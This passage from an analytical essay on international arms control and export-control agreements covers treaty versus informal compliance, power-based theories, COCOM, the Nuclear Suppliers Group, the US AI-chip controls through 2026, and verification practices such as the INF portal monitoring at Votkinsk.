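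Lipson takes reputation more seriously than any other mechanism. He calls the phrase "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" because no outside authority enforces a treaty. He thinks states use the form to stake their reputations publicly, which raises the political cost of a breach. Chayes and Chayes think the effect is large. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence with no treaty in place, the United States would have responded with some military or political move, but that building the same system in breach of the ABM Treaty would have provoked hostility across the board.

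The missile example shows when such a loss of reputation would change a state's decision. In the earlier case, the others detect 60 per cent of violations and respond to half of those, so cheating is worth 3.8 and complying is worth 3. If the cheater also loses r points of reputation for every detected breach, even if nobody rearms, cheating is worth 3.8 − 0.6r, and the state complies if r is at least 1.33. If a detected breach loses it half a point under a political commitment and 2 points under a treaty, cheating is worth 3.5 under the commitment and 2.6 under the treaty, so the state complies only with the treaty.

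If the others detect only 20 per cent of violations and again respond to half of those, cheating is worth 4.6 − 0.2r, and r would have to reach 8 to deter it. Legal force can therefore make up for a hesitant response much more easily than for poor detection, because a breach damages a party's reputation only if others discover it.

The size of r also depends on how much the government cares about the future. Say that a known breach loses a government 0.2 points in every later year because other states stop offering it deals. A government that values each year at 90 per cent of the one before counts the total loss as 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 1.8 points. If it fears for its survival and values each year at half the one before, the total is only 0.2 points. From this, Lipson draws the paradox that states often use treaties to seal promises about war, even though those promises are weakest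 when war is close.

Harsher consequences for breach can be a disadvantage. When a state breaks an agreement, its lost reputation compensates nobody, whereas damages in a domestic contract case go to the injured party. Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that states may choose a soft agreement when the extra losses a hard one would add to violations that would happen anyway outweigh the benefit of the few violations it would deter.

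The last mechanism is **continuity**. A treaty binds the state, so it still applies after an election or a coup, while secret and oral promises constrain later governments much less. Reagan inherited the ABM Treaty and tried to reinterpret it because openly leaving it would have done him more political damage at home. But SALT II, which the Senate never ratified, also survived a change of president. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint, and both sides informally observed it past the date the treaty would have expired. Treaties can also be short-lived by design. Lipson explains that negotiators give arms treaties fixed terms because they can judge the value of limits on known weapons but not on weapons nobody has invented yet.

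### Restraint without a treaty

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic account of informal restraint in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). According to Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, they argued that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their hostility, shared an interest in avoiding all-out nuclear war. They recommended combining explicit agreements with tacit reciprocal restraint, in which each side holds back as long as the other does. They wanted both sides to have reliable command systems and forces that could survive an attack, so that neither would gain by striking first. They treated compliance as a continuing negotiation over what the rules meant, whether anyone was breaking them and how to fix any violations. This is close to the managerial view.

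In the missile example, tacit restraint means that state A postpones its missile and lets B see this. B does the same, and each is ready to build if the other starts. Both get 3 a year without signing anything. As under a treaty, each must be able to see what the other is doing and must care about later years. Lamberth and Scharre cite the Cold War powers' restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. They also point out that when Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the 1925 ban on gas warfare, all three declared that it would cease to bind them if others broke it, which made reciprocity part of the law itself.

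It can be hard to tell whether a tacit agreement exists. The United States did not try to drive the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe in the early Cold War. Some scholars call this an unspoken bargain, but Lipson thinks Washington held back simply because an attempt would have been dangerous and likely to fail. He suggests looking at how a government reacts when the other side changes course, since complaints of betrayal suggest a bargain, while mere surprise suggests that each side was following its own interests.

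Unspoken rules are also vulnerable to accidents. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed only military targets and spared each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended. The two governments had no agreed channel for explaining an error, and they probably would not have believed each other in wartime anyway. The SALT agreements gave Washington and Moscow such a channel in the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise suspicions privately.

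Many informal agreements are explicit, and some are in writing. Lipson gives four reasons for choosing them: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the terms easy to change, or to reach a deal quickly. Several of these reasons applied in the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a conciliatory letter, and President Kennedy accepted its basic terms the next day. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would not invade the island. The two sides relied on messages because they had no time for anything else. The United States also agreed to remove its outdated missiles from Turkey and Italy, but kept that promise out of the written exchange because it would have embarrassed Washington in front of its allies.

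Secrecy can backfire. After the Second World War, West European governments agreed to join an American embargo on exports to the Soviet bloc on condition that Washington kept their help secret. Congress, unaware of their cooperation, passed a law to cut off aid to allies that did not take part.

Lipson's theory leads him to expect treaties in arms control. Missiles take years to build, and governments can watch much of the process by satellite, so they can judge several years ahead what they would give up under a limit. He counts the observance of SALT II as the only major informal arms agreement between the superpowers. His theory favours looser arrangements when a technology changes too fast for either side to know who will benefit from a limit.

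Confidence-building measures are the least demanding kind of restraint. The defence publication War on the Rocks (2026) defines them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They usually don't limit weapons. The first well-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the United States used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two governments agreed in 1972 on ways to avoid dangerous incidents between their forces at sea, and in 1987 they agreed to set up centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks.

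Those examples do not fit neatly into either soft or hard law. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea took effect on signature as an agreement between governments, without a Senate vote. It is binding in international law, but Lipson would place it towards the informal end of the scale because it lacks the full national endorsement that ratification gives.

In the 1990s, many American experts who had once supported treaties came to prefer voluntary measures, which they thought would reduce nuclear dangers faster than years of negotiation and ratification fights. The reciprocal American and Soviet cuts of 1991 had seemed to show that this approach could work. Gallagher thinks the shift also suited people who wanted no constraints and were glad to see the expertise and political support behind treaties decline. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, warn more generally that binding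 and non-binding rules can undermine as well as complement each other. A state that dislikes a binding rule can promote a looser one to weaken it.

### The dispute after New START

New START expired in February 2026, and governments have to decide whether to replace it. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Albertson (2026) argues for a new treaty between the United States and Russia, centred on inspections and information sharing rather than numerical limits. He blames Russia and China for much of the collapse of arms control, but also its supporters for spending effort on statements that states quickly ignored. One of his examples is a declaration on preventing nuclear war that the five recognised nuclear powers issued in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and soon made nuclear threats.

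A treaty that allows inspections but sets no ceiling on weapons would address only one of the two motives for cheating. A government that can inspect its rival has less reason to build weapons out of fear of what the rival might be hiding. But the treaty would not stop a government that builds them to gain an advantage. In that case, it would mainly give other governments warning, so they could decide whether to respond. Such a treaty may be easier to negotiate because neither side would have to give up a weapon.

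War on the Rocks is more pessimistic about treaties. It argues that the great powers have little interest in new arms control agreements and recommends confidence-building measures between the United States and China on AI instead. It acknowledges that such measures usually have no verification or enforcement, that they are easy to abandon, and that negotiating them can become an end in itself. It does not expect them to deter aggression, but says they keep communication open in a crisis and give early warning when a rival suddenly departs from an agreed practice.

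Recent experience doesn't clearly favour either side. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended New START, a ratified treaty. Albertson says the suspension left the treaty a "hollow shell". Within months Russia also announced that it would stop sharing information under the Vienna Document, a non-binding arrangement that grew out of the Helsinki accord. The New START suspension is especially awkward for Albertson's proposal, since a treaty made up mainly of inspections and data exchanges would have little left if one party suspended them.

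His stronger argument concerns how serious agreements come about. He distinguishes aspirational and performative proposals from substantive ones, which deal with an immediate security problem and which defence officials help to shape through formal negotiation inside the government. That gives the people who control the weapons a stake in the result, which a declaration drafted by diplomats may not. But a government could bargain internally with the same care over a political commitment. Access to sensitive sites does not strictly require a treaty either, since Iran admitted inspectors under the 2015 deal.

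### Where the predictions differ

If legal force works through ratification, domestic law and reputation, states should comply better with a treaty than with a political commitment that has the same inspectors and the same balance of power behind it, and the difference should be largest in countries with strong legislatures and courts. Lamberth and Scharre, who think compliance depends mostly on reciprocity, would expect little difference.

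The two views also differ on what happens after a breach. Chayes and Chayes expect most parties to go on complying while they argue with the violator, as the United States did over Krasnoyarsk. On the reciprocity view, the injured side would be expected to respond in kind, and restraint would last only if the violator stopped. Technical help could also test these views, since it should improve compliance if many violations come from lack of capacity, but do nothing for a state that could comply but is cheating.

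The two sides also disagree about how well agreements survive changes of government and technology. If legal force matters, a treaty that has become burdensome should last longer than a promise would, because leaving a treaty means a public fight. Defenders of informal restraint expect a rigid treaty to break when the technology changes, whereas a looser understanding could adapt.

Comparing how well states keep treaties and informal agreements would not by itself show whether legal force improves compliance. If Lipson is right, governments tend to put a promise in a treaty when they can already foresee its costs and benefits. Treaties would then have the better record even if the law added nothing, so any statistical test has to allow for that.

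## The case that power decides, and how a dominant party sets the terms

On the power-based view, the parties' relative strength determines whether an agreement exists, what it requires and who has to obey it. Inspections and legal force may look effective only because the strongest party chose them and uses its power to keep the agreement going.

Colin Gray, a strategist, argued that rivals will not accept limits that matter. The political scientist Stephen Krasner thought that power decides which of several worthwhile agreements states settle on. Lloyd Gruber, also a political scientist, argued that power can draw states into an agreement that leaves them worse off than they were before it existed.

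### Gray's paradox

Gray's *House of Cards* (1992) concludes that arms control has never worked because it cannot. Gray argues that the more reason two states have to fight each other, the less willing they are to limit the weapons they would use. Allies would readily accept such limits but have no use for them. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) applies this argument to the present. He writes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control with Britain or France, while Russia and China are building weapons to overturn the international order that Washington wants to preserve.

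In the missile example, a hostile state that expects to win an arms race may value the race above the 3 points it would get from mutual restraint. In that case, threatening to resume the race would not deter it from cheating.

If hostile states sign an agreement anyway, Gray's followers expect the less scrupulous one to benefit. Trachtenberg's example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that limiting missile defences would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build large offensive forces, but the Soviets' greatest build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the treaty. He thinks Moscow signed to hold back American technology. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that a government that values the negotiating process for its own sake will be slow to act on violations and will keep observing an agreement long after its opponent has stopped.

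The paradox is hard to test. The superpowers signed several major treaties while they were still enemies, but a follower of Gray can reply either that those treaties failed or that relations had already improved enough to make them unnecessary. To rule out both replies, one would have to define in advance how much hostility is too much for arms control to work. Bauer's response to the paradox is that arms control now includes softer measures, such as information exchange, which require less of rivals than giving up weapons.

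Rivals can also sign an agreement without sharing a goal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, stability or advantage. A state can seek advantage by placing stricter limits on its rival, or by proposing an equal limit on a weapon that suits the rival better. The United States and Britain set stricter limits between the wars, when they held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength. The article argues that the Nixon administration had all three aims in the ABM Treaty. Two governments that both want an advantage can still reach a deal if they disagree about whom the terms favour, or if both fear an unlimited race more than the terms. In Trachtenberg's own account of the treaty, a hostile state signed because it expected to gain. Gray's argument is stronger as a claim that hostility limits how much rivals will give up than as a claim that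 they will never agree to anything useful.

### Power picks the agreement

Krasner starts with states that do want an agreement. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) studies radio, telecommunications and satellites, where he found that the main obstacle was disagreement over which rules to adopt, and that fear of cheating mattered much less. Suppose two states need compatible equipment, and each prefers its own standard. A's payoff comes first:

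| | B uses standard X | B uses standard Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses standard X | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses standard Y | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Once both states use X, B has no reason to switch secretly to Y, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 1, so the agreement needs no inspectors. But B would much rather have settled on Y, and no design can give both states a payoff of 4.

Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, describe how Krasner thinks a strong state, A, can set the terms for a weaker state, B. A can keep B out of the negotiations altogether. It can move first, for example by building its network to standard X. If B believes that A will never rebuild, B's best reply is to use X too. A can change the payoffs. If it threatens a penalty that costs B 4 points for using standard Y, both using Y is worth 0 to B, and the only stable outcome is for both to use X.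 A party that needs the agreement less can also threaten to walk away.

In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles. No agreed rules developed, and the stronger states did as they pleased. States did make rules for allocating radio frequencies, where power was more even, and those rules shifted as new technology changed which states were strong. Weaker states also had some influence because each state has one vote in the International Telecommunication Union, so the advanced countries could not entirely ignore developing countries' demands over frequencies and satellite orbits.

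Krasner's model assumes that any gain is worth having. Hasenclever and colleagues also discuss Joseph Grieco, who argues that states worry about who gains more. If an agreement gives A 4 points and B 2, B may refuse because A could later use the difference against it. This objection is weaker for telephone standards than for missiles. The same worry can stop a strong state from taking the largest share, since a rival that would have accepted an equal split may reject an unequal one.

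### When joining is a loss

Moe points out in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) that every state in Krasner's model gains from the agreement. In Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000), some states lose because others have what he calls "go-it-alone power", the ability to benefit from an arrangement even if the rest stay out.

Suppose that A, B and C all sell machine tools to a rival country. A and B want to stop the sales for security reasons, while C earns a lot from them and would rather carry on. C's factories also depend on components that only A and B make, and A and B will withhold these from any country that keeps selling. The payoffs might be:

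| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B go ahead, C stays out | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All three join | 6 | 6 | 2 |

A and B go ahead because 5 is better than 4. C must now choose between 2 and 1, so it joins and has no reason to leave. It would still prefer the original 4, but A and B have removed that option. Someone who saw only that C signed freely and then complied would conclude that the arrangement was good for C.

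Together, the three get 14 points with the arrangement and 12 without it. A and B could give C 2 points to make up its loss and still gain 1 each, but nothing forces them to. Moe makes the same observation about legislatures, where winners who do not need the losers' votes have no incentive to compensate them.

The result depends on A and B doing better without C than they did before. Suppose that C, if it stayed out, could take over all the sales that A and B gave up. Going ahead without C might then be worth only 3 to A and B, and C would know that they wouldn't go ahead. C could hold out for terms worth at least 4, which A and B could accept because payoffs of 5, 5 and 4 also add up to 14. C's bargaining power therefore comes from its ability to undermine an agreement made without it.

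Gruber's cases are economic. After the United States and Canada agreed on free trade, Mexico joined NAFTA, although on Gruber's account it would have preferred no North American bloc at all. Germany and France did something similar to Italy and Britain with the European Monetary System. Moe finds the logic correct but warns that it is hard to calculate what each state expected under the alternatives. Mexico's government asked for trade talks in 1990, a year after the US–Canada agreement took effect, which could mean either that it wanted a bloc or that it feared being left out of one. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join but disputes his explanation for the growth of international institutions.

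In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2009) gives extra weight to states that least mind having no agreement, as well as to those that can remove the status quo. Gruber also notes that many such arrangements leave considerable room to change the terms later, and asks whether unequal power and the prospect of a change of government at home explain this. A dominant party may therefore want weak legal constraints on itself even when it wants strict compliance from others.

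### How a dominant party imposes terms

A threat of force makes refusal dangerous. Moe compares it to a robber who demands "your money or your life". The victim makes a rational choice between the two, but the robber has removed the option of keeping both. Victors limit the options of defeated enemies in the same way, as the Allies did to Germany in 1919.

Parties that go ahead without the others may not need to threaten them. In the machine-tool example, A and B could simply act on their own preferences, and C would still lose its old position.

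Control of a scarce supply or a large market determines how much C loses by staying out. If C could buy its components elsewhere, staying out might be worth 3, and C would not join for a payoff of 2. American export law relies heavily on this kind of control. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the United States claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. A foreign manufacturer may then have to choose between selling to a customer and keeping access to the American tools it uses.

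A dominant party can also write exemptions for itself or its friends, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts five nuclear powers. Selective enforcement can have a similar effect even when the text treats everyone alike, because the party with the resources to investigate and punish decides which violations to pursue.

Supplier controls are a good place to look for these mechanisms because a few countries make the goods and the buyers have no part in negotiating the rules. The controls are also mostly informal, so legal force can explain little of what happens.

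### COCOM and its allies

The United States and its West European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined in 1952. COCOM had no treaty and no inspectors. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could block another's request for an exception.

Washington had great leverage at first because Western Europe depended on American aid. As Europe recovered, its governments pressed successfully for shorter lists. The United States also wanted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions, and most other members followed. In terms of the example, the payoff for defying A had gone up.

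The limits of American pressure were clearest in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment that used American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June it extended its sanctions to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. The Europeans wanted the gas, and Britain, France, Italy and West Germany acted together in telling their companies to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

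Pressure worked much better in the Toshiba–Kongsberg case. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The sellers told the Japanese authorities that the machines were a simpler type that COCOM allowed. A former employee of the trading company involved reported the sale to COCOM in late 1985, but Tokyo at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

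Washington kept pressing, and in 1987 Japan prosecuted the company and barred it from exporting to communist countries for a year. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan and Norway tightened their export laws. In 1988 Congress shut Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company out of the American market for three years and barred the US government from buying most Toshiba products for the same period. An informer revealed the violation, and the punishment had force because the American market was so large. COCOM's rules were no more binding in 1987 than in 1982, but Japan had no strong interest in defending the sale, whereas the Europeans had an interest in the pipeline.

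It is uncertain how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, since its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. COCOM closed in March 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the common enemy that had held its members together.

### Nuclear suppliers and Wassenaar

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group published common export guidelines in 1978. The superpowers' cooperation is a problem for Gray's argument. These two bitter rivals cooperated because the controls mostly limited other states.

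In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that states outside the five recognised nuclear powers could buy reactors and fuel only if they accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. India refused to open its military facilities, so the rule excluded it. The United States later wanted India as a partner and customer, and lobbied the group for an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to object. Each could have blocked the exemption, because the group works by consensus, but they gave way and it was approved on 6 September 2008. India undertook, among other things, to separate its civilian and military facilities, and reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

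When India later applied for membership, China led the opposition, and in 2016 the group did not admit India. The consensus rule gave Austria and China the same formal veto, but China could bear the consequences of using it against American wishes. China also built more reactors for Pakistan, which does not accept full safeguards either, arguing that an earlier contract covered the reactors. The United States gained less commercially than it had hoped, and no American company built a reactor in India in the following fifteen years.

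The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. It is not legally binding, and each member decides for itself what to export. Russia is a member and China isn't. Changes to the control lists need consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates.

Russia could use the consensus rule to hold up Wassenaar's lists, but it could not stop the United States and some allies from coordinating controls outside the group. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, and let companies export these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent rules.

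### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted alone, although it needed other countries' help. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies make many other essential tools. If both countries had kept selling, American toolmakers would have lost their Chinese customers to foreign competitors, and China could still have bought many of the tools.

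The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 and did not publish it. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and Dutch controls on some advanced lithography machines followed in September. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target. A few weeks before the understanding, the Dutch trade minister had said that the Netherlands would not simply sign up to the American rules.

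Washington could restrict ASML's exports even if the Dutch government refused to, because the company's machines contain American parts. In October 2023 it extended its own rules to some older Dutch machines. When it widened its foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. By joining, both governments kept control over their own exporters. This fits Gruber's model, but there is also a simpler explanation. Both governments justified their controls on security grounds and may have wanted similar ones anyway. Their public reluctance suggests that American pressure affected at least the timing and scope of the controls.

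Washington later loosened its rules on chips. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, an older but still powerful processor. Under a rule published in January 2026, officials review each application individually instead of presuming they will refuse it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips, buyers must have screening procedures, and the United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the country.

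Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing then restricted the imports. A US commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some under case-by-case licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

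By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would have been about 100,000, a sixth of the number waiting. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them.

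The day before, the Trump administration had moved to restrict Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power in data centres abroad, which they can do without importing any chips. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the new rules limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, and increase scrutiny of exports to several countries. The owners of those data centres need the chips, but most are in third countries that had no say in the American decision.

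China has begun to use the same kind of power. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and that it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). As of December 2026, both governments restrict technology exports, and Beijing also restricts imports of American chips.

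### What the controls cost

Evasion is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know. Renting chips abroad was often legal, but the November rules closed that gap by making it a potential violation, which someone now has to detect.

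Licensing can leave gaps too. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026), found that the Commerce Department had approved a buyer called New Matrix whose listed address was an empty building. Corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that the head of the export control bureau had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If both accounts are right, the US government was weakening its own rule, and other suppliers who gave up Chinese sales at its request would have reason to doubt that their restraint served a purpose.

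Substitution is the effect of the controls that most threatens American power, because Washington can use chips as leverage only while China wants to buy them. James reports that Chinese-made chips were taking over the Chinese market by the time the H200s arrived. American controls are probably not the only cause, since Beijing was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, but they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they might otherwise have ignored. By refusing legal H200s, Beijing also showed that it was willing to go without good chips for a time to build its own industry.

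China has mostly **retaliated** by restricting materials whose supply it dominates. It required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, from August 2023, and for several rare earths from April 2025. After the November 2026 rules, its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The article also cites a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. While demand exceeds supply, American companies lose little by giving up Chinese sales, but that could change quickly if demand for AI chips fell.

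These costs do not show that the controls failed, since delaying a rival by a few years may be worth a great deal to the government that imposes them, even if the rival eventually catches up. But the delay is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how many advanced chips China would have bought or made without the controls.

### Ikenberry's reply

If each use of power encourages others to escape it, a dominant party might do better to use less. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000), a study of the settlements that followed major wars, makes this argument. A state that emerges from a war much stronger than the rest can dominate the others, abandon them, or turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. To build a lasting order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither exploit nor abandon them, which it does by accepting rules and institutions that limit its own freedom as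 well as theirs.

The machine-tool example can illustrate the trade. A and B each get 6 when C joins on bad terms, which give C 2. Suppose they offer C better terms instead, so that A and B get 5.5 each and C gets 3. C would have joined for 2, but if it later finds another source of components, staying out might become worth 2.5. C would then stay if it gets 3 and leave if it gets 2. If C leaves, A and B fall back to 5 each.

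Over ten years, A gets a total of 55 if it offers C the better terms. If A insists on the bad terms and C leaves after four years, A gets 4 × 6 + 6 × 5 = 54. If C leaves after six years, A gets 56. A therefore does better by offering the better terms if C would otherwise leave before the end of year five. The advantage is larger if C, once outside, could supply the rival and spoil the whole arrangement. A and B would then be back at 4 a year, and a departure after four years would leave A with 48.

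Good terms alone may not persuade C, because A could go back to the old terms after C has closed its own component research. Ikenberry therefore stresses institutions that are hard to undo, such as alliances and organisations with agreed procedures, which reduce what a state can gain from a temporary advantage. He thinks very unequal power makes such a bargain easier, because the leader has more to offer and the weaker states have more to fear if there is no bargain. He also thinks democracies can make the bargain more credibly, because institutions between them are harder to abandon.

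Ikenberry's main evidence is the order the United States built after 1945, with NATO, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and the alliance with Japan. Many scholars expected these ties to loosen when the Soviet threat ended, but they held through the 1990s, even though the United States by then led its nearest rival by a wider margin than any leading state had in three centuries. Ikenberry acknowledges that Washington also tried to bind itself as little as possible. Some realists explain the same stability by arguing that the United States was too strong for anyone to balance against, and others by arguing that it used its resources to reassure its allies. Ikenberry was writing only a decade after the Cold War, so he could not observe what would happen once the American lead narrowed.

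COCOM gives Ikenberry's argument some support. Its members could block one another's exceptions, including American ones, and it lasted more than forty years, while the pipeline sanctions that Washington imposed on its allies collapsed in five months. But COCOM's members were mostly democracies facing a common enemy, conditions that favor any agreement. Ikenberry's reasoning applies least well to rivals. Better terms may make an ally a more reliable partner, but a rival may use the extra resources to catch up. A dominant state also has a reason to refuse the bargain if it believes that others will need its supplies for a long time, or if its leaders care mainly about the next few years.

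## How compliance is checked and what the checks have caught

The enforcement view assumes that others can catch a violation in time to respond. Every method of checking misses something, and how realistic the assumption is depends partly on the technology and on how much access the parties give each other. Missile silos stay in one place for decades and show up on satellite photographs, but a tank for growing anthrax can look much like a tank for making vaccine.

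### Watching from outside

States accept national technical means, such as satellites, more readily than other kinds of verification, since a government gives up little by permitting surveillance it could not easily prevent. The 1972 limits on American and Soviet missiles relied on them entirely. Moscow had refused inspections for fear of espionage (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Treaties can make satellites more useful by forbidding the parties to jam them or hide mobile missiles under nets.

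Satellites are best at detecting large structures that take years to build. The United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar by satellite in 1983, when construction was well under way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. The radar never went into service. Satellite photographs reveal much less about what happens inside buildings or how many warheads a missile carries.

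Nuclear explosions are easier to detect. A network of about 300 stations monitors the ground, oceans and atmosphere for their vibrations and samples the air for radioactive particles. The network was set up under the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests even though the treaty has never entered into force. The main doubtful case is from 1979, before the network existed, when an American satellite recorded a flash over the southern oceans that may or may not have been a bomb.

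Defectors, spies and whistleblowers have exposed some of the worst violations, but they are not a reliable way to check compliance. National intelligence agencies pass tips to international inspectors only when they choose to.

### What states declare and what inspectors see

In a data exchange, each party lists the number, type and location of the items that the agreement limits. Baker notes that even a dishonest list helps, because detailed lies are easier to disprove. A rival would have to know about most of a state's bases to disprove a national total, but if the state reports a figure for each base, a visit to one of them may be enough. Syria was caught in a similar way after it said that the large quantities of the mineral barite it had bought were for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms. The shipping documents listed the use as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries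 after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor.

Inspectors then check the list on site, mostly by counting, weighing, and measuring with tape. Choosing sites at random and at short notice makes it harder for the host to prepare. But the host escorts the inspectors everywhere and may check their equipment, and usually they can go only to places on the list. They also take time to arrive. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors named the site they wanted to see after they had landed, and the host then had up to nine hours to get them there, which was enough time to drive a truck away but not to dismantle a missile base.

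### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty, which entered into force in June 1988, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both conventional and nuclear, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States declared 31 facilities and the Soviet Union 133. That summer, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites. American and Soviet inspectors together recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

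By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspections continued for another ten years to check that neither side was rebuilding. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states over the whole period.

The most unusual arrangement was permanent monitoring at a factory gate. The Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and was still assembling the longer-range SS-25 there, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was in the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived beside the plant and checked what came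 out, day and night, for thirteen years, but they could not go inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how they weighed and measured railcars and had the right to look inside an opened canister eight times a year. Soviet inspectors kept the same watch on a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week.

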